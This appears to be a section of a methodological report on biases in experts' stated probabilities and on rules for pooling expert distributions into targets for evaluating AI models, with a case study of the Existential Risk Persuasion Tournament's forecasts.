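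Discussion may also do harm that doesn't show up in such scores. If seven experts at 0.6 and three at 0.2 all move to 0.5 after an hour's discussion, the three may have pointed out a trial that the other seven had missed, or everyone may have deferred to the most senior person in the room. The final answers are the same either way, and they contain no record of the disagreement. Organisers should therefore keep the private first answers as well as the final ones, and ask anyone who changes an answer to write down why.

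## Biases in experts' stated probabilities and what reduces them

Experts' probabilities can be wrong in predictable ways even before they hear from the rest of the panel. Pooling doesn't remove an error that the whole panel shares, so any model trained to match the pooled probability will inherit it.

### Overconfidence

The form of overconfidence that matters most for a reference distribution is overprecision, which means giving ranges too narrow to contain the truth as often as they should. Research on whether experts are overconfident has reached mixed conclusions, partly because authors define the word differently, according to the review *Are experts overconfident?*. On overprecision, though, the results mostly agree. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, collected several earlier measurements of professionals:

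| Who answered | Stated confidence | How often the range contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields | 90% or 95% | Typically 40–60% |
| Currency experts and well-informed novices, forecasting a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Auditors estimating account balances, after detailed training | 98% | 93% |

Economic forecasters do no better than most of these groups. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) summarises a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. According to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors at short horizons but not beyond a year. Contested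 questions probably resemble the longer forecasts, since the experts have had little chance to learn how wrong they tend to be.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether knowing a subject reduces overconfidence. They asked 92 students at the University of California San Diego and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, people gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than the novices' but were also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. An evaluator who builds a target from expert answers should therefore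 trust the centres of the distributions more than their widths.

The largest body of evidence from working panels comes from the Classical Model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. If every expert's probabilities were accurate, only about 5% would fail. An expert would fail, for example, if their 90% ranges contained the true value for only five of ten seed questions. An accurate expert would do that badly only about 1 time in 600.

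The three-quarters figure reflects more than overconfidence, because experts also fail the test if their ranges are too wide or their medians are nearly always too low. Passing doesn't prove that an expert is accurate, since ten or so questions can't detect small errors. But narrow ranges seem to be a large part of the problem. In these studies, experts who give narrower ranges tend to be less statistically accurate, so an analyst who favours experts because they sound precise will often favour the less reliable ones. Resources (2016) notes, however, that the correlation weakens among the most accurate experts.

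Park and Budescu show that combining several people's ranges can reduce the overconfidence of the individual ranges, though it can't when all the experts give the same narrow range.

### Anchoring, availability and the layout of the question

People who anchor start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it too little. An expert who first writes down a best estimate may then set the bounds too close to it. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, list anchoring among several proposed causes of overconfidence, all of which they say have only weak empirical support. Another proposed cause is limited working memory, which lets people consider only a few relevant facts at once, so their estimates vary too little.

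In SHELF and IDEA, experts give the extremes before their best estimate, partly to prevent anchoring. Three online experiments tested this order with adults in the United States and Canada. Participants answered 18 questions with percentages, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. Half gave a best estimate first, and half gave it after a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence in that range. If people anchored on their best estimates, the first group should have given narrower ranges. In the main analyses, which covered 179, 217 and 154 people, the order made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, the stated confidence or the hit rate. Giving the bounds first made best estimates slightly more accurate overall, by 0.285 standard deviations, but only one of nine separate tests was significant. Organisers can keep the order because it adds no work,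 but they shouldn't expect it to eliminate overconfidence.

An anchor from outside may be more harmful to a pooled target. If the evidence summary opens with a trial that found 12 extra cases of gut inflammation per 1,000, every expert on the panel starts from that figure. Their estimates are then biased in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the bias. Organisers can reduce the risk by presenting the full range of findings together.

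Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A gastroenterologist may remember patients who fell ill after eating a lot of processed food, but rarely meets the people who ate the same food and stayed well. A panel of gastroenterologists could share this error, but including people who run dietary trials would bring in other cases. Neither anchoring nor availability has a standard size in experts, so an analyst cannot simply subtract a fixed amount to correct for them.

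The way a form divides a range into boxes can also change experts' answers. People with weak views tend to spread probability evenly over the boxes they see. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the additive carboxymethylcellulose causes more than 5 extra cases per 1,000. One form has three boxes, one of them above 5, and another has five boxes, three of them above 5. If her answer falls halfway between her real credence and an even spread, she will give about 27% on the first form and 40% on the second. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) cites research in which numerical judgements also changed depending on whether the scale used whole or decimal numbers and on the range that respondents expected to use. All the experts on a panel normally see the same form, so pooling their answers won't remove the effect. Organisers can check for it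 by giving half the panel a different set of boxes.

### Motives and group pressure

Experts may also state a probability that differs from what they believe. One reason is that people like precise answers, so giving them can help an expert's reputation. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would probably prefer an estimate of $480,000–$520,000, which misses the price, over one of $200,000–$800,000, which includes it but is of little use to a buyer. An expert who wants to appear knowledgeable therefore has a reason to give too narrow a range.

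Funding and advocacy can shift the centre of experts' estimates as well as change their width. Suppose seven independent experts give the claim about the additive a probability of 0.4, and three with ties to its manufacturer give it 0.1. The average is 0.31 with all ten and 0.4 without the three. Comparing the two averages shows how much the conflicted experts change the result, but not whether money influenced them, because they may have seen company data that the others haven't. The same check works for experts who have campaigned against the additive.

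Motives are hard to separate from honest error, even with years of data. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, by Broer and Kohlhas, finds that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too strongly. This fits both models in which forecasters make mistakes of judgement and models in which they choose forecasts strategically. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, by Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), favours the first kind of explanation. The large study of economic forecasts also found little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). That is only mildly reassuring for other panels, since an economist who forecasts inflation usually has less at stake than a toxicologist who assesses their employer's product.

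An expert's stated probability can be biased because she misjudges her own uncertainty or because she knowingly reports a number other than her credence. Training in probability can help with the first problem but not the second. Since a contested question has no answer to score, organisers can't reward honesty with a proper scoring rule and have to rely on disclosure, written reasons and the choice of panel.

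Group pressure distorts the answers experts give after their private ones. In the earlier panel, seven experts say 0.6 and three say 0.2, so the mean is 0.48. If everyone moves halfway to the mean just to be agreeable, the answers become 0.54 and 0.34. The pooled probability stays at 0.48, but the gap between the camps halves, so an evaluator who uses the spread as a target will understate the disagreement. If everyone instead moves halfway towards a senior colleague who said 0.6, the pooled probability rises to 0.54 without any new evidence. SHELF's "rational impartial observer" is meant to guard against this, but Williams and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

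### Words in place of numbers

Some organisers avoid numbers and let experts say that a claim is "likely". The IPCC has tried to fix the meaning of such words in its guidance by defining "likely" as a probability of 66–100% and "very unlikely" as 0–10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists contributing to those reports. They asked what range of probabilities each of four phrases stood for, both on its own and in a sentence from a report. When the phrases expressed high confidence, 50% of the ranges given for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell within the official range. With medium confidence, the shares were 18% and 20%. Among 111 respondents who identified with a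 single discipline, 29% matched the guidance on none of their eight answers.

The scoring was strict, since a scientist who read "likely" as 60–80% counted as wrong. The guidance also causes some of the confusion, because it generally reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence and so offers no clear rule for reading "likely (medium confidence)". The respondents moved their bounds towards 50% when they saw medium confidence, as if weaker evidence made the event itself less certain, which is a sensible reading but not the official one.

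Some respondents doubted that the scales suited their field. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" That question is too vague to answer with a single probability, as is whether an additive is "bad for the gut".

An evaluator who converts words into a numerical target can therefore introduce a large error. The midpoint of the official range for "likely" is 0.83, but a scientist who wrote "likely (medium confidence)" may have meant something nearer 0.65. That difference is larger than many of the model errors an evaluator would want to detect. Asking the expert for a number avoids the problem. If only a written report exists, the evaluator should treat the phrase as a wide range.

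### Changing the question

The simplest of several ways to reduce overconfidence by changing the question is to ask for each bound of a range separately. Instead of requesting an 80% range, the organiser asks for a number that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two requests are logically equivalent. But in an experiment that Mandelkern and a co-author describe in an online essay, ranges requested in one go contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges built from separate bounds did so 57% of the time, which is still far short of 80%. Thinking about each end separately may lead people to search their memory twice. Another team found a similar effect when it asked different people for each bound, so the direction of the result seems solid. The gap also means that the wording of the question produces part of the overconfidence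 that researchers measure.

With the four-step question, which IDEA uses, experts give a range and then choose their own confidence level for it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on specialists in three studies. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts, 21 and 24 people, estimated rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The second and third studies also compared the method with a three-step question that omits the confidence step. Experts were less overconfident with the four-step question by 0.61 standard deviations, but the interval around that estimate was 0.04 to 1.18, so the true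 benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

In the online experiments on question order, which used the same four questions, the 80% ranges contained the truth 62–67% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the specialists' because the two groups estimated quantities that differed in difficulty. But they suggest that ranges from the four-step question usually remain somewhat too narrow, even though it is one of the few remedies researchers have tested on experts in their own fields.

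Asking people to divide 100% among intervals covering the whole range has a weaker record of reducing overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies and found that this usually increased overconfidence, although early work had found the opposite. The early finding was plausible because the method makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. An organiser may still need a full distribution from each expert in order to pool them, but shouldn't assume that providing one has made anyone more cautious.

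A newer alternative avoids direct estimates. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, a computer program asks people to make choices and builds a range from the values that their choices have not ruled out. In four experiments covering judgements of perception, general uncertainty about facts, and forecasts, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses than eight methods that ask for values directly.

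### Reasons against one's view

Asking experts why they might be wrong is a popular remedy for overconfidence. In a classic experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, listing counterarguments reduced overconfidence when participants chose between answers, but the method seems to work less well when experts give ranges.

Ferretti and colleagues asked 110 undergraduates in Turin to estimate ten quantities, such as the area of Italy. After giving a lowest and highest value, some students had to say whether they could think of an explanation for a truth outside those limits. If they could, they widened the range. Others considered a bet in which they would pay €100 if the truth lay below their lowest value and receive €1 if it didn't. Someone who cares only about average winnings should refuse this bet if the chance of losing is above 1 in 101, so a student who claimed to be absolutely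 sure of the limit but refused the bet had given too narrow a range. Both methods improved the ranges only slightly. A bet on which side of the median the truth would fall was quite effective at correcting the medians.

*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* reports two further experiments in which counterarguments and hypothetical bets again did little to widen people's ranges. Automatically stretching a person's first range, then asking for the whole distribution, again worked better, particularly when people gave probabilities for fixed values instead of values for fixed probabilities. Counterarguments may still be worth collecting on a contested question, because they show an evaluator why the experts differ.

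### Training and feedback

Weather forecasters are very well calibrated, and they learn almost every day whether they were right. In one study, auditors who had received detailed training and could revise their answers gave 98% ranges that contained the truth 93% of the time. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so the auditors may have been good at the task before the training.

Better evidence comes from a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament in which thousands of people predicted hundreds of events. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and training reduced the gap. But most of the questions were about whether an event would happen, and people tend to be less overconfident on those than when they give ranges for unknown quantities.

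Economic forecasters also get regular feedback and are still badly overconfident, so experience with known outcomes isn't enough. Kadane and Fischhoff argue that people need prompt, unambiguous feedback and incentives to be candid about uncertainty. A forecaster who learns a year later that inflation was higher than she expected can blame an oil shock. If she instead answers 20 practice questions in an afternoon and sees that only 11 of her 90% ranges contained the true answer, she can't easily blame outside events.

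Experts on a panel about a contested question can get this kind of practice only on related questions with known answers. It is uncertain whether the lesson carries over. An expert might learn to give wider ranges for measured laboratory effects and still be overconfident about long-term harm in people, a subject on which no result has ever shown her to be wrong.

### Correcting ranges afterwards

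If experts remain overconfident, an analyst could widen their ranges after the panel. Suppose an expert estimates that the additive causes 4 extra cases of inflammation per 1,000, with a 90% range from 1 to 7. On 20 seed questions, her 90% ranges contained the truth 10 times, a hit rate of 50%. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean and 50% lies within 0.674. The corrected distance from her estimate to each bound is therefore

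3 × 1.645 / 0.674 ≈ 7.3

The new range runs from −3.3 to 11.3, where a negative number means the additive prevents cases. The probability of more than 5 extra cases rises from 0.29 to 0.41, which is enough to change some decisions. IDEA's simple rule for converting ranges to a common confidence level would instead multiply the distance from the estimate to each end of the range by 90/50, giving 4 ± 5.4. On the same assumptions, that range would contain the truth only about 78% of the time.

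The correction depends on how her errors are distributed. If they follow a double exponential distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal one, the corrected range is about 4 ± 10. The correction also works only if her ranges are too narrow but not systematically too high or too low. If she always underestimates harm, the wider range will still be centred too low.

Twenty questions also give only a very rough hit rate. Ten hits out of 20 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 27% to 73%, so the right multiplier for her range could be anywhere from 4.7 down to 1.5. More importantly, the correction assumes that she is as overconfident about the additive as she was on the seed questions. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 expert 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. *Expert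 Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* (Lin and Wang) found that experts varied less than the questions and the true values did. An expert's past hit rate may therefore be a rather weak guide to her next answer.

Kadane and Fischhoff raise a more basic objection to a simpler kind of correction, in which the analyst replaces each stated probability with another according to a fixed rule. If experts' 90% claims and 10% claims both come true half the time, the analyst changes both figures to 50%. But suppose an expert divides the possible results of a trial into ten ranges and gives each a probability of 10%. The corrected probabilities then add up to 500%. To keep the total at 100%, the rule must leave 10% unchanged. It must then leave 90% unchanged too, because nine of the ten ranges together have a probability of 90%. The same argument works for any other fraction, so no rule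 based only on the stated number can correct it and still obey the laws of probability.

This proof doesn't rule out the widening in the example, which treats the middle of a distribution differently from its tails. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, propose a method of this kind that adjusts an entire distribution with a single parameter. But people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, perhaps because they expect to get about 70% right and stay close to that figure. An analyst who measures overconfidence on hard seed questions and uses it to correct answers to easier ones would therefore make good probabilities worse. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), an online discussion among statisticians, expects no mathematical fix to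 work consistently but thinks better questioning might help a lot.

Correcting an expert's answer replaces her judgement with a number she may not accept, and on a contested question nobody can check whether the correction improved the answer. It is better to show her the seed results and a stretched range while the panel is still running, and ask her to answer again. If an analyst still corrects the answers later, the original distributions should stay in the record so that an evaluator can see how much of any gap between a model and the target comes from the correction.

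## Combining experts' distributions, and when to keep them apart

An evaluator who has run a panel has one distribution from each expert and usually wants a single target. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) found no established theory of how to combine experts' opinions, so researchers compare rules for combining them by the accuracy of the results. The simplest rules can produce very different targets from the same panel.

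### Three rules

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. If fᵢ(x) is the density of expert i's distribution at the value x, meaning the height of the probability curve there, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the pool is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight. A constant c then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

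f(x) = c × Πᵢ fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

Quantile averaging averages values instead of probabilities. The new 5th percentile is the average of the experts' 5th percentiles, and so on for every other percentile. If Fᵢ⁻¹(r) is the value below which expert i puts a probability of r, then

F⁻¹(r) = Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(r)

The weights in the examples below are equal unless stated otherwise, though an analyst can also base them on the experts' scores on seed questions.

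Suppose two experts estimate how many extra cases of gut inflammation the additive carboxymethylcellulose causes per 1,000 people. Both give normal distributions. The first has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Distribution | Mean | 90% interval | Probability of more than 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.001 |
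| Second expert | 8 | 3.1 to 12.9 | 0.84 |
| Linear pool | 5 | 0.7 to 11.8 | 0.42 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.6 | 0.4 to 4.8 | 0.04 |
| Quantile average | 5 | 1.7 to 8.3 | 0.50 |

The linear pool is wide because it includes the gap between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. The logarithmic pool stays close to the first expert, whose narrower distribution gets nine times the weight in the pooled mean. The quantile average is a normal distribution halfway between the two experts' distributions, with a standard deviation of 2. A model that gave a probability of 0.42 would match the linear pool exactly but look badly overconfident about harm when compared with the logarithmic pool.

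Quantile averaging can produce a distribution that every expert rejects. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% intervals of [0, 1] and [10, 11]. The averaged interval is [5, 6], which is as narrow as either expert's and lies outside both. Each expert gives a probability of less than 5% to a range that has a 90% probability under the averaged distribution. The linear pool would keep the two peaks and put almost no probability between them.

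The logarithmic pool may do no better here. If both distributions are normal, it gives exactly the same [5, 6]. If they have the thicker tails of a double exponential distribution, it spreads the probability almost evenly from 0.5 to 10.5. Experts who state only two or three percentiles haven't specified the tails of their distributions, so the result depends on which curve the analyst picks.

### What each rule preserves

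For a yes-or-no claim, the logarithmic pool averages the experts' log odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). With seven experts at 0.6 and three at 0.2, it gives 0.47, close to the linear pool's 0.48. The two pools diverge when an expert is nearly certain. If one expert says 0.5 and another says 0.001, the linear pool is 0.25 and the logarithmic pool is 0.03. If any expert says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the others say.

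Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, mention two properties that advocates of the logarithmic pool value. The first is that Bayesian updating gives the same result whether it is done before or after pooling. Suppose the ten experts learn of a study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each expert multiplies their odds by four, so the seven move to 0.86, the three move to 0.5, and the linear pool becomes 0.75. If the evaluator instead updates the old linear pool of 0.48 directly, the result is 0.79. The logarithmic pool gives 0.78 in either order.

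An evaluator who used the logarithmic pool could therefore update a target after a new study without reconvening the panel. But this only works if the experts agree on how strongly the study supports the claim, and on contested questions they often don't. The linear pool's inconsistency disappears if the evaluator shifts weight towards the experts who considered the study's result more likely beforehand.

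The second property is that the logarithmic pool preserves independence. Suppose one expert gives each of two claims a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both consider the claims unrelated. Both rules give each claim 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 for both claims being true, as it should if they are unrelated, but the linear pool gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. The higher figure may be reasonable if the experts differ because one has a better theory, since learning that the first claim is true is then evidence for that expert's theory and so for the second claim. An evaluator who tests a model on combinations of claims should pool the experts' probabilities for each combination, because multiplying the pooled probabilities of single claims would lose this connection.

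The linear pool has a different advantage, which seems more important for contested questions. Its probability for a claim doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides up the alternatives. Suppose two archaeologists assess what mainly caused the Bronze Age collapse. The first gives drought 0.6, invasion 0.39 and earthquakes 0.01, and the second gives drought 0.2, invasion 0.01 and earthquakes 0.79. The linear pool gives drought 0.4 however the alternatives are divided. The logarithmic pool gives drought 0.38 if the evaluator asks only about drought or no drought, but 0.70 if the evaluator lists all three causes, which is higher than either archaeologist's credence. This happens because one archaeologist nearly rules out earthquakes and the other nearly rules out invasion, so the logarithmic pool gives both a low probability and drought a higher one.

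### How quantile averaging performs

Quantile averaging has a poor record on real panels. Colson and Cooke report a test of combined distributions on seed questions from 33 expert studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The quantile average failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 studies, where chance would explain about two failures, and at the 0.1% level in 9. The best single expert on each panel, picked with hindsight, failed in only 7.

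*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) extended the comparison to 49 studies. At the 5% level, quantile averaging failed in 28 of them and the equal-weight linear pool failed in 2, about as many as chance would produce.

Analysts often average quantiles without noticing, such as when they average experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the linear pool was quite close to 200. Across 570 predictions from many panels, the average of the medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equal-weight pool. This may be partly because a few very high answers can raise an average but hardly move a median. Taking the median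 of the 48 medians might also have helped.

Lichtendahl and colleagues defend quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). They prove that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and always a lower variance. They also compared the two rules on economists' probability forecasts of US growth and inflation, and the quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

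These results conflict less than they seem to. McAndrew and colleagues cite a proof that if every expert is calibrated, the linear pool of their distributions is too wide. But most experts on technical panels give ranges that are too narrow, and the linear pool's extra width compensates for this. Its good record in Cooke's data therefore depends partly on two errors cancelling out. Quantile averaging doesn't compensate in this way, so it needs experts whose own ranges are about right or who disagree little. Economists forecasting next year's inflation from the same published data probably disagree less than two camps on a contested question.

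This also means that better training could worsen the linear pool's calibration, because the experts' ranges would widen and make the pool too wide. McAndrew and colleagues describe corrections that adjust the spread of each expert's distribution before pooling or reshape the pool afterwards. An analyst would have to tune these corrections on seed questions.

Another option is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this gives better calibration than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. In the ten-expert example, the median is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the three dissenters said 0.01, so the median is a poor summary of a panel with a serious minority view.

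### Pushing the pool towards 0 or 1

All these averages can be too cautious when experts hold different evidence. Suppose two experts start from 0.5, each sees a separate and independent trial, and each arrives at 0.7. Any average of their answers is 0.7. But someone who had seen both trials would multiply the odds of 7/3 from each, get odds of about 5.4, and conclude that the claim has a probability of 0.84. Making a pooled probability more extreme to allow for this is called extremizing, and *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* is a well-known case for it. A simple version multiplies the average log odds by a factor a:

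log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (average of the experts' log odds)

The right factor a depends on how much evidence the experts share. If ten experts all say 0.6 after reading the same papers, a is 1 and the combined probability stays at 0.6. If each has seen separate evidence, a is 10 and the combined probability is 0.98. When the evidence behaves like equally precise, normally distributed measurements, a equals the effective number of independent experts. With the correlation of 0.67 used earlier, ten experts count as 1.4 independent ones, and the combined probability is 0.64.

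The formula also assumes that the experts started from 0.5. If two experts began at 0.05 and separate trials moved each of them to 0.2, the combined evidence supports a probability of 0.54. The formula would instead push their pooled 0.2 towards zero. On a contested question, experts share much of their evidence and may not agree on a starting point. An evaluator then has little basis for choosing a, so the unadjusted pool is a more defensible target.

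### The case against combining

Some researchers think that analysts should often leave experts' distributions separate. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan generally prefers to display the range of judgements. He argues that if experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. David Keith, who worked with Morgan on a study of climate experts, objected to combining distributions in a 1996 essay because the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that it is right. This objection is especially strong for panels like Morgan's, since he picks experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field and doesn't try to draw a representative sample.

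Suppose half a panel believes the additive thins the gut's mucus and expects 11 extra cases per 1,000, while the other half believes it passes through harmlessly and expects 1. Each expert's standard deviation is 1. The linear pool of their distributions has two peaks and a mean of 6, but it gives only about a 1 in 740 chance that the true number lies between 4 and 8. If an analyst replaces the pool with a single bell curve of the same mean and spread, that chance rises to about 30%. A model trained to state the mean would tell users to expect 6 extra cases per 1,000, which every expert considers almost impossible.

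The mean and the smooth curve cause the problem in this example. The two-peaked pool describes the situation well, with half its probability near each camp's answer. But as Keith points out, nothing in the pool justifies the height of the peaks, which depends on the weights.

Granger Morgan also warns that analysts should never feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model. This is too strong if the pooled quantity is the model's only input, because running each expert's distribution through the model separately and averaging the results would give the same average output. The danger arises when the model has several inputs. Suppose one expert thinks that 100,000 people eat a lot of the additive and that it causes 10 extra cases per 1,000 of them. Another thinks that 1,000,000 people eat a lot of it and that it causes 1 extra case per 1,000. Both predict 1,000 cases. If the analyst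 averages the inputs first, the model multiplies 550,000 people by 5.5 cases per 1,000 and predicts 3,025. The analyst should instead run the model for each expert and combine the outputs.

The best answer to Keith and Morgan is that someone may have to act before the dispute is settled. Suppose a ban on the additive costs €4 million a year, and each extra case per 1,000 costs society €1 million. The ban is worth it if the first camp's mechanism is right and harm is €11 million, but not if the mechanism is wrong and harm is €1 million. If w is the weight on the harmful mechanism, expected harm is 1 + 10w, and the ban pays for itself when w exceeds 0.3. A regulator who receives two labelled positions without weights still has to choose, and either choice implies a judgement about whether w is above 0.3. If the experts' distributions aren't pooled, the regulator has to make that judgement,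 and probably knows less about mucus than the experts do.

Experts' own probabilities for each theory are a better source for w than a head count. Granger Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which each expert judged how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. On the additive panel, even an expert who favours the harmless explanation might give the other mechanism a 20% chance. Averaging these probabilities gives a weight that reflects how likely the experts think each theory is, as well as how many of them support it.

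Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, address the complaint that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief. They start with a decision maker's own prior distribution and update it by Bayes' theorem, treating the experts' answers as data. They group experts by their written reasons and assume stronger correlations within groups than between them, so having many members adds less to a group's influence. On 45 expert studies in the TU Delft database, the method had a better logarithmic score than individual experts, equal weighting or the Classical Model. The resulting distribution is the decision maker's own belief, but it depends on that person's prior and assumptions about correlation. An AI developer using the method to set a target would have to decide whose prior to start from.

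### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, a forecasting tournament tested whether discussion could bring two groups closer to agreement on questions that nobody can settle for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the participants worked through four stages from June to October, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers awarded prizes for well-reasoned explanations.

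The organisers couldn't wait for the answers for years after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Closer predictions earned better scores. This rewards people for understanding each other's views, but people who do that well may or may not be right about the questions themselves. Superforecasters scored higher, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

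The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
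|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because no result would embarrass them soon. The format may also have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament doesn't show that live discussion would have failed.

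The selection of participants affects any pooled estimate. According to another comment, which quotes the full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If an evaluator treats each group's median for extinction from AI as one credence, the linear pool is 1.7% and the logarithmic pool is 1.1%. Weighting the medians by the number of people who answered, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, lowers the linear pool to 1.0%.

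The disagreement also seems to be about more than how soon powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the economy to a similar degree. Among those who responded, the assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the gap must come from what each group expects such AI to do.

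In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute analysed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were on their own subjects. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

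Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. On climate technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

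These results support pooling forecasts on short-term questions, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the results give almost no help in weighting the two groups on extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. An evaluator could reasonably trust the superforecasters a little less on the speed of AI progress, but that wouldn't settle a disagreement about what powerful AI would do.

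### Choosing between one target and several

An evaluator can decide between a single pooled target and a set of labelled positions in four steps:

1. Group the experts by the reasons they gave. Experts with the same number may have different reasons, and experts with different numbers may share a model of the world.
2. If everyone uses roughly the same model and differs over its inputs, make the linear pool the target and keep its whole shape.
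3. If the groups use incompatible models, work out what the user should do if each group is right. If the answer is the same, the linear pool is still good enough.
4. If the answer changes, use one labelled distribution per group as the target, and state the weight at which the decision flips. If the user needs a single number, give the pooled probability together with the weights behind it.

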